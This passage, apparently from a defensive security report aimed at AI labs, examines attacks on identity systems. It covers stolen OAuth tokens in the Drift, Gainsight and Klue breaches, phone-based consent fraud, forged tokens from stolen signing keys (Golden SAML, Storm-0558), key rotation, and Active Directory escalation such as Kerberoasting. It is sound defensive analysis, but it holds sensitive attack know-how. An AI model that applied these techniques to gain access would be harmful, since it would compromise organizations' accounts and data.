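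Customers also control many of the settings that determine how useful a stolen session is. BeyondTrust recommends shorter sessions and a second factor at every sign-on, and warns customers to check which policies cover the programming interface. Zaman and colleagues advise monitoring for new users, changed permissions and sessions without a proper login. An alert for any new connection to an outside identity provider would cover the kind of attempt made at 1Password. These measures matter most for administrator accounts, because an intruder who controls one can create new ways in that still work after the stolen session ends.

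A large customer may also be able to ask its supplier for separate systems. When the intruder copied Okta's list of support users, the list did not include customers in two of Okta's high-security US government environments, because Okta ran a separate support system for them.

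## Stolen OAuth tokens and abused application permissions

The session cookies in Okta's support files would have expired on their own, usually within hours or days. An OAuth grant, a standing permission that lets one application act in another, can last for years. In autumn 2025, attackers read companies' customer records with tokens that were at least two years old.

Attackers have abused OAuth grants by stealing tokens from the vendors that store them, by tricking employees into approving a malicious application, and by taking over an existing application with broad permissions.

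### How an employee makes a grant, and why it lasts

Suppose a sales team wants the chatbot on its website to save inquiries in Salesforce, a cloud service where companies keep customer records.

1. An employee clicks "connect" in the chatbot's settings. The chatbot sends the browser to Salesforce with a list of the permissions it requests, called scopes.
2. Salesforce makes sure that the employee is logged in, shows the scopes and asks for consent.
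3. Salesforce returns a short-lived code, which the chatbot's vendor exchanges for an access token and a refresh token.
4. The vendor stores the refresh token on its own servers and uses it to get a new access token whenever the old one expires.

The company's identity provider is involved only in step 2, and only if the employee has to log in. After that, the vendor's software presents a token and nobody logs in, so Salesforce never asks for a second factor. Changing the employee's password usually makes no difference either, because the vendor never had the old one. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) warns that a malicious application with a grant bypasses multifactor login, password resets and login monitoring. To stop the application, someone has to revoke its grant.

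An administrator can also give an application its own permissions, which don't depend on any employee's account. Microsoft (2024) advises security teams to look closely at these applications because they may have more access than they need.

### Tokens stolen from vendors

A vendor with many customers may store a refresh token for each of them, so one break-in can expose hundreds of companies. This happened to Salesloft, whose product Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarizes an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. Between March and June 2025, an attacker with access to Salesloft's GitHub account downloaded code and looked for secrets. The attacker then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other applications.

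From August 8 to 18, the attacker used these tokens to copy records from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judge in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker mainly wanted to collect credentials. The attacker searched the copied data for AWS access keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Customers sometimes paste such secrets into support cases, so stolen sales and support records could give the attacker access to systems that had no connection to Drift.

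Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe, but by August 28 Google had confirmed that the attacker had also used Drift's email connection to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the stolen tokens covered hundreds of services that customers could connect, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

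In June 2026, an attacker stole customers' tokens from Klue, which sells market intelligence to sales teams. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), the attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add code to the service that connected Klue to its customers' applications, and collected their access and refresh tokens. Encrypting stored tokens gives limited protection against this kind of attack, because the service has to decrypt the tokens to use them. The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it* reports that the attacker got in with a credential from a 2022 pilot. Klue had abandoned the integration but never revoked the credential.

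The Klue attacker worked quickly. Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) dates the earliest activity to June 11, and Klue cut off access to Salesforce the next day. Datadog also found bursts of requests that failed because the attacker asked for more data than Salesforce would return at once or for tables the account could not read. Established integrations rarely produce such bursts, so security teams can treat them as a warning sign.

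On November 19, 2025, Salesforce told Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships, that someone outside Gainsight's network was using its tokens. The next day, Mandiant received an email from the apparent attackers containing 285 of the tokens. According to Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, customers had issued the tokens between October 2017 and August 2023. The attackers had tested about 250 of them on October 22 to see which still worked.

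Nobody has established where these tokens came from. Gainsight's logs covered only one year, and the full set had last existed in its systems around August 2023. The Drift breach is a possible source, since Gainsight was also a victim of it, according to CPO Magazine. However, the Drift attacker could have obtained the full set in 2025 only by finding an old copy, because Gainsight had replaced all but about 23% of the tokens by late 2025.

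| | Salesloft Drift | Gainsight | Klue |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got the tokens | From Drift's AWS environment | Unknown | With code added to Klue's integration service |
| When the attacker used them | August 8–18, 2025 | October–November 2025 | June 11–12, 2026 |
| Organizations affected | More than 700 | Estimates range from "a handful" to more than 200 | More than a dozen confirmed; extortionists claim 195 |
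| What the attacker wanted or took | Credentials in customer and support records | Account, contact and support records | Business contacts, support cases and sales information, used for extortion |

The Gainsight estimates probably measure different things. The higher one comes from Google, while Gainsight's chief executive, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), was counting customers whose data was known to be affected. The figure of 195 for Klue comes from a second criminal group, which says it obtained the stolen data and which had a reason to exaggerate.

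No AI lab appears among the confirmed victims of the Drift or Klue incidents. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise* collects statements from 31 companies, and FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) lists 15 that confirmed an impact from Klue. These lists cover only a fraction of the organizations involved, so a lab could have lost data without announcing it. OpenAI is on the list of connected services, so attackers may have obtained tokens for Drift customers' OpenAI accounts, but that would not be a breach of OpenAI itself.

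The confirmed victims include companies with strong security teams. BeyondTrust and Cloudflare both caught the misuse of their Okta sessions in 2023 but later lost Salesforce data through Drift, and BeyondTrust was affected again through Klue. Bugcrowd, the platform that received the report of OpenAI's forum flaw, was also a Drift victim, but it said the attacker did not reach information about its customers' vulnerabilities.

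### A phone call and a false Data Loader

An attacker can also persuade an employee to make a new grant. In a campaign that the FBI says began in October 2024, criminals phoned employees, posed as IT support and offered to close a ticket about a connection problem. They sent the employees to Salesforce's real page for connecting applications and had them enter a code. This linked the company's account to an attacker-controlled copy of Data Loader, Salesforce's own program for importing and exporting records in bulk.

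Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) reports that the criminals sometimes named the application "My Ticket Portal" to match their story. They later replaced Data Loader with their own scripts and began registering their applications from hacked accounts at unrelated organizations instead of from new trial accounts.

A hardware security key offers little protection here, because the employee is on the genuine site and has logged in. Good monitoring can still limit the damage. In one case, the criminals had copied only about 10% of the data when the victim detected them and revoked their access. In another, they made small test requests before copying entire tables. Some criminals also used stolen employee credentials to get into the victim's Okta and Microsoft 365 accounts.

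Google, which develops the Gemini models, was a victim of similar activity in June 2025. Of these cases, this is the closest to a breach of an AI lab, but the Salesforce account held contact details and notes about small and medium businesses. Google described the stolen data as basic and largely public. CPO Magazine also counts Google among the victims of the Drift breach, but Larsen and colleagues say Google was never a Drift customer.

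Google advises companies to let only a few trusted administrators authorize new applications, and to consider keeping a list of approved ones. Most employees then couldn't do what the caller asked. Criminals could still phone an administrator, but they would have fewer people to try, and a lab could give those people specific training.

### An old test application at Microsoft

The attackers in the previous cases were mainly criminals seeking data to sell or use for extortion. Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, also used OAuth applications when it broke into Microsoft's corporate email. Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024.

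After getting into an account in an old test tenant, the group found a test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. The group created more applications and a new user account to consent to them. It then used the test application to give the new applications a role that allowed access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Microsoft notes that attackers use applications this way to keep their access even if they lose the account they started with.

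The test application was dangerous mainly because it could give permissions to other applications. Wiz's *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment* infers that it could also create new applications, although Microsoft did not confirm this. An application with both powers is effectively an administrator, and a lab should protect it like one. An approval process for employees would not have stopped Midnight Blizzard, because the group already controlled an application that could assign the permissions. Microsoft could have prevented this step by removing the old application or its access to the corporate environment.

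### Why the attackers could not use Okta's Drift tokens

Okta also used Drift, and the attackers obtained its tokens and tried to use them. The attempts failed. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) credits a set of controls that the company had required of its important software suppliers since late 2023:

- single sign-on for employees;
- automatic creation and removal of accounts;
- limits on the network addresses from which employees can log in;
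- limits on the addresses and client software that can use a machine's token;
- detailed logs and alerts.

Okta does not say which control stopped the attackers, but the limit on machine tokens seems the most likely. The attackers used tokens that Salesforce had already issued, so controls on employee logins would not have applied. Drift published the IP addresses its traffic came from, and Salesforce lets customers restrict a connected application to chosen addresses. Clari/Salesloft told customers to treat any successful connection from another address as suspect, but many customers had apparently not blocked such connections in advance.

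The security company Sophos used Drift without connecting it to Salesforce, and later confirmed that its Salesforce data was unaffected (Sophos, 2025). Its Secureworks business had shut down its own copy of Drift and all its connections in April 2025, about four months before the thefts. Neither company needed to detect the attacker, because there was no Salesforce grant to steal.

Address limits work less well when an attacker controls the vendor's servers. The Klue attacker could run code inside the integration service and might have been able to send requests from addresses that customers had approved. But Klue reported connections from outside addresses, so a limit would probably have blocked at least some of the theft. Okta also recommends tying each token to a cryptographic key held by the client, but an attacker inside the vendor's service may be able to use that key too.

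### What Microsoft added in July 2026

On July 13, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced new tools for finding misused grants in Salesforce. Its Defender security products now show, in near real time, which connected application carried out an action and what permissions it had. They also list applications with powerful permissions and those inactive for long periods, such as 90 days. Each application gets a risk score from 0 to 100, and a security team can set a score that triggers an alert or another response.

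Near-real-time alerts might have shortened the Drift thefts, which continued for ten days. With Klue, there would have been much less time to act on them. Searching for inactive applications could help find abandoned integrations, but it would not single out an old token for an application in regular use, as at Gainsight.

The July tools cover only Salesforce, and the new event monitoring requires Salesforce Shield, a separate product. The tools do not change what employees can approve or how long a token lasts. A lab also needs to protect grants to its email, chat and code. Microsoft already had alerts for suspicious applications that read Exchange mailboxes, and it listed them in its guidance on Midnight Blizzard. A lab would need other tools for services such as GitHub and Slack.

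### Grants to assistants and coding agents

AI labs probably have many grants, because their employees use AI assistants and coding agents heavily. An assistant that answers questions about a project may need to read email, shared files and chat. A coding agent needs to read a repository and often needs to propose changes. As the OpenAI forum case showed, whoever controls an employee's coding agent can use its connection to internal code.

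These grants are more sensitive than most of those involved in the Salesforce thefts. A website chatbot mainly needs customer contacts, while an assistant with access to a researcher's email and chat could expose unpublished methods, security discussions and credentials that colleagues have shared. A vendor that connects to several services may hold several tokens for the same employee. Even Klue, a sales tool, offered connections to Slack, Google Drive and SharePoint.

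A lab that makes its own assistant avoids giving these tokens to another company, but it still has to store them. If the assistant is also a public product, a flaw in it could expose the lab's internal data. The lab could reduce this risk by running a separate copy for employees, with its own token storage and login system.

### A policy for grants, and what it costs

The table below gives one possible policy for a lab. The renewal periods are judgments about risk and convenience, and a lab could reasonably choose others.

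| What the application can do | Who approves it | Network limit | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| See an employee's name and email address | The employee | None | Remove after 90 days without use |
| Read one employee's calendar or selected files | The employee, from an approved list | Where the vendor supports it | Every 90 days |
| Read email, chat or internal code, or propose code changes | The security team | Required | Every 30 days |
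| Act across the whole organization or change permissions | Two administrators | Required | Every 30 days, or at the end of the task |
| Enter the weights environment | No outside application allowed | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Approval has the most obvious drawback, since employees have to wait before they can try a new tool. If the wait is long, some will copy work into a personal account instead, where the lab can't see or revoke anything. A list of approved applications and fast decisions on low-risk requests would help. Microsoft advises that employees should rarely consent to applications that ask for offline access, which lets an application keep working without another login. A lab could therefore send all such requests to a reviewer, but many useful assistants need offline access, so reviewers would have many requests to handle.

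Narrow scopes reduce what a thief can take, as does keeping less data in the connected service. Dynatrace, a software company affected by the Drift breach, lost only business contact information because it did not keep support cases in Salesforce. Microsoft lets administrators restrict an application to particular mailboxes, and a lab could use this to keep an assistant out of the security team's email. The assistant will then miss some answers, and employees may ask for wider access. Some services don't offer narrow enough scopes. GitHub, for example, can't limit an application to part of a monorepo.

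When network limits work, they barely affect employees, but administrators have to maintain them. An integration stops working if the vendor changes its addresses without warning. Coding agents that run on laptops may have no fixed address, so a lab might have to route their traffic through its own network. The lab could also refuse to buy products that don't support address limits, as Okta does for important suppliers, but this would exclude some tools that employees want.

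Most of the Gainsight tokens would have been useless long before 2025 if they had been set to expire. Gainsight's chief technology officer, Prem Parameswaran, writes that vendors commonly used long-lived tokens because frequent expiry breaks integrations and automated work. After the incident, Gainsight began replacing tokens every few hours and accepting each refresh token only once. If a thief copies a refresh token and the vendor uses it first, the thief's copy no longer works.

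Automatically replacing tokens doesn't help much if the thief acts first or can keep collecting new ones from the vendor, so grants also need a fixed end date. This inconvenienced Gainsight's customers when Salesforce began enforcing a 30-day limit on the repaired connection. Gainsight had not expected the limit and warned that data transfers might pause until someone authorized the connection again. Frequent renewals could also teach employees to approve requests without reading them, which would make a fraudulent phone call more likely to succeed. A named administrator should therefore handle renewals for shared integrations, with a reminder before the deadline.

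A lab also needs a complete list of its OAuth grants, with an owner for each, so that it can revoke them quickly when a vendor reports a breach. During the Drift incident, Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves. The list should include old test applications and every application that can change another application's permissions.

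## Custody and rotation of the keys that sign tokens

A thief who copies a token-signing key can forge tokens, and the identity provider has nothing to revoke because it never issued them. A company can revoke a stolen OAuth grant, by contrast, because the service that issued it keeps a record of it. Spies have forged tokens in at least two major campaigns, once with keys they stole from organizations that ran their own identity software and once with a key belonging to Microsoft.

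### How a signature works, and what a stolen key allows

Many identity providers sign tokens with RSA, a method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The provider picks two large secret primes and multiplies them to get a number n. It publishes n and a small number e as its public key. It also uses the primes to calculate a number d, which it keeps secret.

1. The provider runs the token's contents through a hash function, which turns them into a number h. Changing one character of the token changes h.
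2. The provider calculates the signature s = h^d mod n, the remainder after dividing h^d by n. It attaches s to the token, along with an identifier for the key.
3. The relying party finds the public key with that identifier in a list the provider publishes. Most applications keep a copy of the list, called a cache, so that they don't have to fetch it for every login.
4. The relying party calculates s^e mod n and hashes the token itself. If the two results match, the signature is valid.

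A valid signature shows only that the signer had the private key and that nobody has changed the token since. A thief with the key can put any employee's identifier in the subject field, a recent time in the login field and the highest value in the field for login strength. An application that requires multifactor login checks that last field, so it accepts the forged token. The provider's logs show no login, and resetting the employee's password does not stop the thief. If the environment that holds the model weights accepts tokens signed with that key, the thief can also forge a token for a program that has permission to read the weights.

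An application can still defend against a forged token, for example by refusing connections from unfamiliar network addresses. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) advises against granting access only because a token is valid. But a forged token bypasses any check that the identity provider makes at login, such as whether the employee's laptop is up to date.

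### Golden SAML and the SolarWinds campaign

The security company CyberArk described this attack on November 21, 2017, for applications that use SAML. *Golden SAML* (Reiner, 2017) explained that a forger could pose as any user, with any privileges, and in some cases as a user who did not exist in the application. The name refers to the "golden ticket", a similar forgery of the Kerberos tickets used in Windows networks. The attack relies on a stolen key rather than a flaw in SAML, and the attacker usually steals the key by gaining administrator rights on the server that holds it.

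Three years later, attackers used the technique in one of the largest known espionage campaigns. They had hidden malicious code in Orion, an IT management product from SolarWinds, and thousands of organizations installed it. At some of them, according to Galluzzo and Regenscheid, the attackers took over administrator accounts for Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), Microsoft software that lets an organization issue its own tokens. They obtained the signing certificates and forged SAML assertions to read valuable email. Semperis (2024) attributes the campaign to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group that later abused an old test application at Microsoft.

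The victims of the wider campaign included the US Treasury and the National Nuclear Security Administration, though some victims may not have suffered token forgery. The public record is less complete than it might have been. ProPublica reports that the US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021 and ordered it to review SolarWinds first, but the board never did.

Golden SAML remains one of the most effective ways to forge identity in Microsoft environments, according to Mathew (2026), writing for Google's incident response firm Mandiant. During a recent test of a client's defenses, Mandiant found that replacing AD FS certificates by hand can leave active signing keys exposed in a Windows storage area that administrators may not be monitoring. A company that replaces its key as a precaution could therefore make the new one easier to steal.

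Moving to a cloud identity provider removes the AD FS server but not every copy of a key. Semperis described a variant called Silver SAML, which targets applications such as Salesforce that rely on Entra ID. Entra ID lets a customer import a signing key made elsewhere, and copies of that key may remain on an administrator's computer or in a shared folder. A lab can avoid this by letting Entra ID generate the key.

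### The 2016 Microsoft key

In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China read email from several US government agencies, including more than 60,000 messages from one of them. The group used tokens forged with a key that Microsoft had issued in 2016 for consumer accounts.

Two separate failures made the old key useful to attackers. Duo quotes the Cyber Safety Review Board's finding that Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed because it had problems strengthening its consumer key systems. If Microsoft had kept to the plan and its services had stopped accepting the key, the tokens forged two years later would have failed. The key should also have worked only for consumer email, but because of a fault in how Microsoft validated tokens, its business email service accepted the key too.

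Nobody has established how the group got the key. On September 6, 2023, Microsoft said the most probable source was a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when a program fails, which the group could have reached during a 2021 intrusion. Microsoft soon determined that it had no evidence that the dump contained the key. The board, quoted in The Stack, criticized Microsoft for leaving the claim uncorrected for more than six months. ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response* dates the correction to March 12, 2024. The Record reports that when the board finished its review, Microsoft still could not show that it knew how the theft had happened.

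This uncertainty limits confidence in the repairs, because Microsoft can close every route it considers plausible without knowing whether the attackers used any of them. Retirement dates for keys and correct validation of tokens are valuable partly because they limit the damage from a theft that nobody has noticed or explained.

### Where to keep a signing key

The US standards agency, NIST, worked with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write its guidance on token forgery with both campaigns in mind. Galluzzo and Regenscheid published the draft on December 22, 2025, with comments open until January 30. NIST (2026) announced the final version, IR 8587, on September 15, 2026. The guidance is for federal agencies and their cloud suppliers, but Galluzzo told Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, that anyone who uses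 tokens to manage access can draw on it.

The draft describes four ways to store a key. The simplest, software isolation, keeps the key in a separate part of an ordinary server. It is cheap and fast, but an intruder with enough control of the server may be able to copy the key. The draft allows it only for systems where a breach would have a low impact.

A hardware security module (HSM) gives the strongest protection of the four. It is a tamper-resistant device that generates, stores and signs with keys internally, so the private key never has to leave the device in readable form. The draft requires HSMs for high-impact systems. For moderate-impact systems, it also permits a security chip built into the server, or confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts part of the memory so the server's operating system can't read it. These alternatives are often less isolated than an HSM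 or give an attacker more to probe.

Backups need the same care, since keeping the working key in an HSM doesn't protect a readable copy on a backup drive. The draft recommends encrypting backup keys with another key held in tamper-evident hardware, and having at least two people take part whenever staff handle important keys manually.

An HSM prevents copying of the key, but it signs whatever an authorized program sends. An intruder who controls the identity provider's server may be able to use the HSM to sign a false token that relying parties will accept. This is still better for the defender than a stolen key, because the intruder has to stay connected to the HSM to make new tokens, and the HSM can log each request.

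Removing the intruder from the server is not enough, however, because the intruder could have requested a token that expires in ten years and saved it. The security team should therefore replace the key too, even though nobody copied it. Applications can also reject any token with an unusually long lifetime. The draft recommends that ID and access tokens last no more than an hour.

A provider can make it harder to get a false token signed by putting a small, isolated signing service in front of the HSM. Only this service may use the key. Before it requests a signature, it can check that a login took place, that the token names the right user and that the expiry time is within the limit. An intruder on the provider's public login server would also have to pass these checks. The checks fail if the intruder takes over the signing service itself, so that service should have few functions and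 few administrators. For further protection, an organization can split the power to sign between several parties.

### What Microsoft has done with its keys

After the Storm-0558 attack, Microsoft started a company-wide security program called the Secure Future Initiative. Its original plan, according to SecurityWeek, was to keep signing keys encrypted in storage, in transit and during use.

By September 2024, Microsoft was generating, storing and automatically rotating the token-signing keys for Entra ID and consumer accounts in its managed hardware security module (HSM) service, as TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* describes. Microsoft (2025) reported in April that it had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which encrypt their memory while they run, and was moving the Entra ID service. By November 2025, it had moved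 about 95% of Entra ID's signing virtual machines to confidential ones.

These changes address both copying and false requests. The HSM protects the key, and the confidential machines make it harder for someone with access to the host computer to interfere with the signing software. They don't help if an intruder can exploit a flaw in that software from outside.

Microsoft also worked on the validation fault. When each team writes its own code to check tokens, one can easily forget to check where a key is valid. In September 2024, Microsoft's standard validation code covered 73% of the tokens that Entra ID issued for Microsoft's own applications. Microsoft reported 90% in April 2025. The remaining applications don't necessarily have faults, but each needs its own review.

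In The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025), Charlie Bell, who led Microsoft's security division, cautiously described the improvements as helping against the routes Microsoft suspects the attackers used. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says three of the program's objectives have reached their target and three are nearly complete. Its summary does not name them or give a newer figure for signing keys.

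A lab that uses Entra ID depends on the cloud supplier to protect the signing key, because the supplier holds the key and the lab can't choose how to store it. The lab can still ask whether its tokens share a signing key with other customers' tokens, and who can use that key. The draft recommends that each key sign tokens for the smallest practical group, such as one customer, and requires that a key made for one group never work for another.

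A lab that ran its own identity provider would control the key, and a theft elsewhere would not affect it. But the lab would have to protect the key as well as a large cloud company does, against the same intelligence agencies. The SolarWinds attackers stole AD FS keys from organizations that were responsible for protecting their own. Running its own provider makes most sense for a lab that can afford HSMs and a dedicated team, and whose system is small enough for that team to watch closely.

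### How to replace a key without locking everyone out

Rotation means replacing a signing key on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a theft. The provider can't simply switch keys, because applications that haven't yet received the new public key would reject every new token.

1. **Publish.** The provider generates a new key pair and adds the public key to its list. It continues to sign with the old key.
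2. **Overlap.** The provider waits until relying parties have fetched the updated list. They now accept both keys.
3. **Switch.** The provider starts signing with the new key. Tokens signed with the old one keep working until they expire.
4. **Retire.** The provider removes the old public key from its list and destroys every copy of the private key, including backups.
5. **Clear caches.** Each relying party deletes its own copy of the old public key.

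When signing keys are rotated, applications are most likely to miss the last step, which is to stop trusting the old key. Wes (2026), in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, warns that a custom application may keep trusting an old certificate in its cache. Many SAML applications also rely on a certificate that an administrator uploaded by hand, so someone has to update each application separately. The security team should test each important application with a token signed by a retired key and confirm that the application rejects it.

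Automation makes frequent rotation practical and reduces mistakes like the one Mandiant found, but not every product provides it. In January 2026, *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, 2026) compared the draft with Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, and found that automatic rotation of signing keys was still on the project's list of future work.

If the provider knows that someone has stolen the key, it should skip the overlap and remove the old public key at once. Employees will have to log in again, and some applications may stop working until an administrator updates them. A lab that has practiced this will be more willing to do it when a key is stolen.

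### How much time rotation takes from a thief

Suppose the provider replaces its key every R days, and applications keep accepting the old key for C days after the switch because of the overlap and their caches. A thief who copies the key once, t days after the provider started signing with it, can use it for another (R − t) + C days.

If the theft is equally likely at any time, t averages R/2. The stolen key therefore works for R/2 + C days on average and R + C days at most. The table applies these formulas to the longest periods the draft recommends, with C set at one day, and adds daily rotation for comparison.

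| Type of system | Rotation period | Average useful life of a stolen key | Longest useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organization's own system | 1 year | 183.5 days | 366 days |
| Cloud service with a separate key for each customer | 3 months (90 days) | 46 days | 91 days |
| Cloud service with a key shared by several customers | 30 days | 16 days | 31 days |
| Daily rotation | 1 day | 1.5 days | 2 days |

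A key that gives access to a lab's weights environment should change at least monthly, because the contents may be worth more than those of many ordinary companies combined. The draft gives an organization's own system the longest period, a year, because a theft would affect only that organization, but this is a poor reason for a lab to wait that long. Microsoft's 2016 key was about seven years old when Storm-0558 used it, more than 80 times the 30-day limit for shared keys.

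Very frequent rotation helps less if caches are slow to refresh. With a cache time of seven days, moving from monthly to daily rotation reduces the average from 22 days to 7.5, but even hourly rotation could not bring it below seven. At that point, shortening the cache time would help more.

Where the provider stores its next key also matters. If it generates that key a full period early and stores it beside the current one, a thief who copies both can use the current key for R/2 days on average and the next one for another R days. With monthly rotation and a one-day cache, the average total rises from 16 days to 46.

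All these figures assume a single theft. If the thief can steal each new key as it appears, rotation won't lock them out until the security team finds and closes the route they use. Rotation does force the thief to come back, which gives the team another chance to notice. It can't undo what the thief has already done, and a few minutes with a forged administrator token may be enough to create an account that doesn't depend on the key.

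### Old RSA keys and quantum computers

An attacker who can factor n, the public number in an RSA key, into its two primes can calculate the private exponent d on their own computers, where no HSM will record it. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit RSA number with the help of Claude, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The public record had been 829 bits from 2020 until that month. Weis said that many organizations with large fleets of data-center GPUs could now break 1024-bit keys.

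By the standard estimate for the best known factoring method, factoring a 1024-bit number would take roughly 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, which is feasible for a state or a large company. Factoring a 2048-bit number, the usual minimum today, would take about a billion times as much work as factoring a 1024-bit one.

Few identity providers now sign with 1024-bit keys, but an application may still trust a 1024-bit certificate that its provider stopped using years ago. Anyone who factors the RSA modulus in that certificate can forge tokens for the application, even if the provider destroyed the private key. A lab should therefore list every key that its applications accept and remove the 1024-bit ones.

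A sufficiently large quantum computer could break longer RSA keys too, along with the elliptic-curve keys that some providers use instead. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing both. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST will deprecate (discourage the use of) both at every approved key size after 2030.

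Hardware may slow the move to post-quantum algorithms for organizations that need government-validated equipment. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 validation records in December and found only six for HSMs that covered either of two new post-quantum algorithms. One of the two is for agreeing on encryption keys, so fewer than six may cover post-quantum token signing.

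Switching to quantum-resistant algorithms is less urgent for token signing than for encryption in one respect. A spy can record encrypted messages now and read them when a quantum computer becomes available, but a token forged then with a 2026 key will be useless if every application has stopped accepting that key. Labs still need time to prepare, because each relying party has to support the new signatures before the provider can switch.

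### Finding tokens that the provider never issued

A forged token can have a valid signature, so a security team can't rely on signatures to detect forgeries. The most direct method is to compare the tokens that applications accepted with the tokens the provider issued. Any token that appears only on the applications' list was either forged or left out of the provider's records. Microsoft's investigators recognized the Storm-0558 forgeries by this mismatch, because the tokens should have come from Microsoft's identity system but had not.

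MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials*, part of a public catalog of attack techniques, recommends looking for accepted SAML logins without the events that normally come before them, and for unusual lifetimes, issuers and user details. The first check works best if the identity provider and the service accepting the login both record a hash of the whole token. If they record only its identifier, a thief could copy the identifier from a genuine token into a forged one.

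An HSM adds a third record, of the signatures it has made. Together, the three records can help investigators tell different attacks apart, as long as the intruder can't alter them.

| What the attacker did | HSM recorded a signature | Provider recorded issuing the token | Application recorded accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the key and signed elsewhere | No | No | Yes |
| Asked the HSM to sign a false token | Yes | No | Yes |
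| Changed an account so that the provider issued a real token | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The main difficulty is collecting the records. A lab may use hundreds of applications, and some vendors don't share detailed login logs or keep them for long. Log entries also arrive late or go missing, which causes false alarms. If the comparison is made an hour after the login, the thief has already had an hour of access. A lab should start with the applications that can reach its weights, code and administrator tools.

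An application can avoid the delay by exchanging a code for each token directly with the provider, as in the OpenID Connect login described earlier. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that this gives the provider a chance to detect forgeries, because a forger has no genuine code to present. However, many programming interfaces accept an access token from the caller and check only its signature. A lab could require the interfaces that give access to model weights to check each new token with the provider. Those interfaces would then refuse new connections whenever the provider was down, and they would still accept a genuine token that the provider had issued to an attacker who controlled the directory.

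## Taking over Active Directory and its link to the cloud

An intruder who controls the directory can get genuine tokens instead of forging them. At many companies, the main directory is Active Directory, Microsoft software that runs on a company's own servers and manages its accounts, groups and Windows computers. Companies often link it to Entra ID so that employees can use one password in the office and in the cloud. An intruder can use the same link to move between the two directories.

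The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes 17 common attacks. Active Directory is hard to defend partly because every ordinary account has enough permission to look for weaknesses in it and exploit them.

### Domain controllers and the krbtgt key

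A domain is a set of accounts and computers that share one Active Directory database. A domain controller is a server that keeps a copy of this database and checks logins, usually with a protocol called Kerberos.

1. When an employee logs in, their laptop proves to the domain controller that it has the right password. The controller returns a ticket-granting ticket, which names the employee and their groups. It encrypts this ticket with the key of a built-in account called krbtgt. The ticket lasts ten hours by default.
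2. To open a file server, the laptop sends the ticket back and asks for a service ticket. The controller decrypts the first ticket, copies the employee's name and groups into a new one, and encrypts that with the file server's key.
3. The laptop presents the service ticket to the file server, which decrypts it and decides what the employee may open.

In the second step, the domain controller accepts the first ticket because only something with the krbtgt key could have made it. The security of the whole domain therefore depends on that key. Unlike RSA signing, Kerberos uses the same secret key to make and check tickets, so the key has to be on the domain controllers and ends up in their backups too.

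### From one employee's account to the whole domain

An intruder usually starts with an ordinary account, perhaps from a phished employee, and looks for one with more rights. Service accounts, which run software such as databases, are a common target. Any user can request a service ticket for one, and the domain controller encrypts that ticket with a key made from the service account's password. The intruder can then guess passwords on their own computers until one decrypts the ticket. This attack, called Kerberoasting, works only if the password is weak, but some service accounts have both weak passwords and full administrator rights.

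The best fix is a managed service account, for which Active Directory sets a 120-character password and changes it automatically. Where software doesn't support these accounts, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends a password of at least 30 characters.

Microsoft has also made guessing slower. Attackers prefer tickets encrypted with RC4, an old cipher, because testing each guess takes very little computation. The newer AES tickets require thousands of rounds of hashing per guess. According to Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026), domain controllers began to use AES by default with the April 2026 updates. The July updates removed the option to go back to the old default, according to Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026). Administrators can still allow RC4 for a particular account, and attackers can still guess a short password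 under AES.

An intruder can also use certificates to gain administrator rights. Many companies run Active Directory Certificate Services, which issues certificates that employees and computers can use to log in. Administrators define templates for these certificates, and one common mistake lets any user request a certificate in someone else's name without approval. An intruder can then request one in the name of a domain administrator. Administrators should either stop requesters from supplying the name or require a person to approve each request. The certificate server also needs strong protection, because an intruder who copies its private key can make certificates for anyone. Keeping the key in a hardware security module prevents it from being copied.

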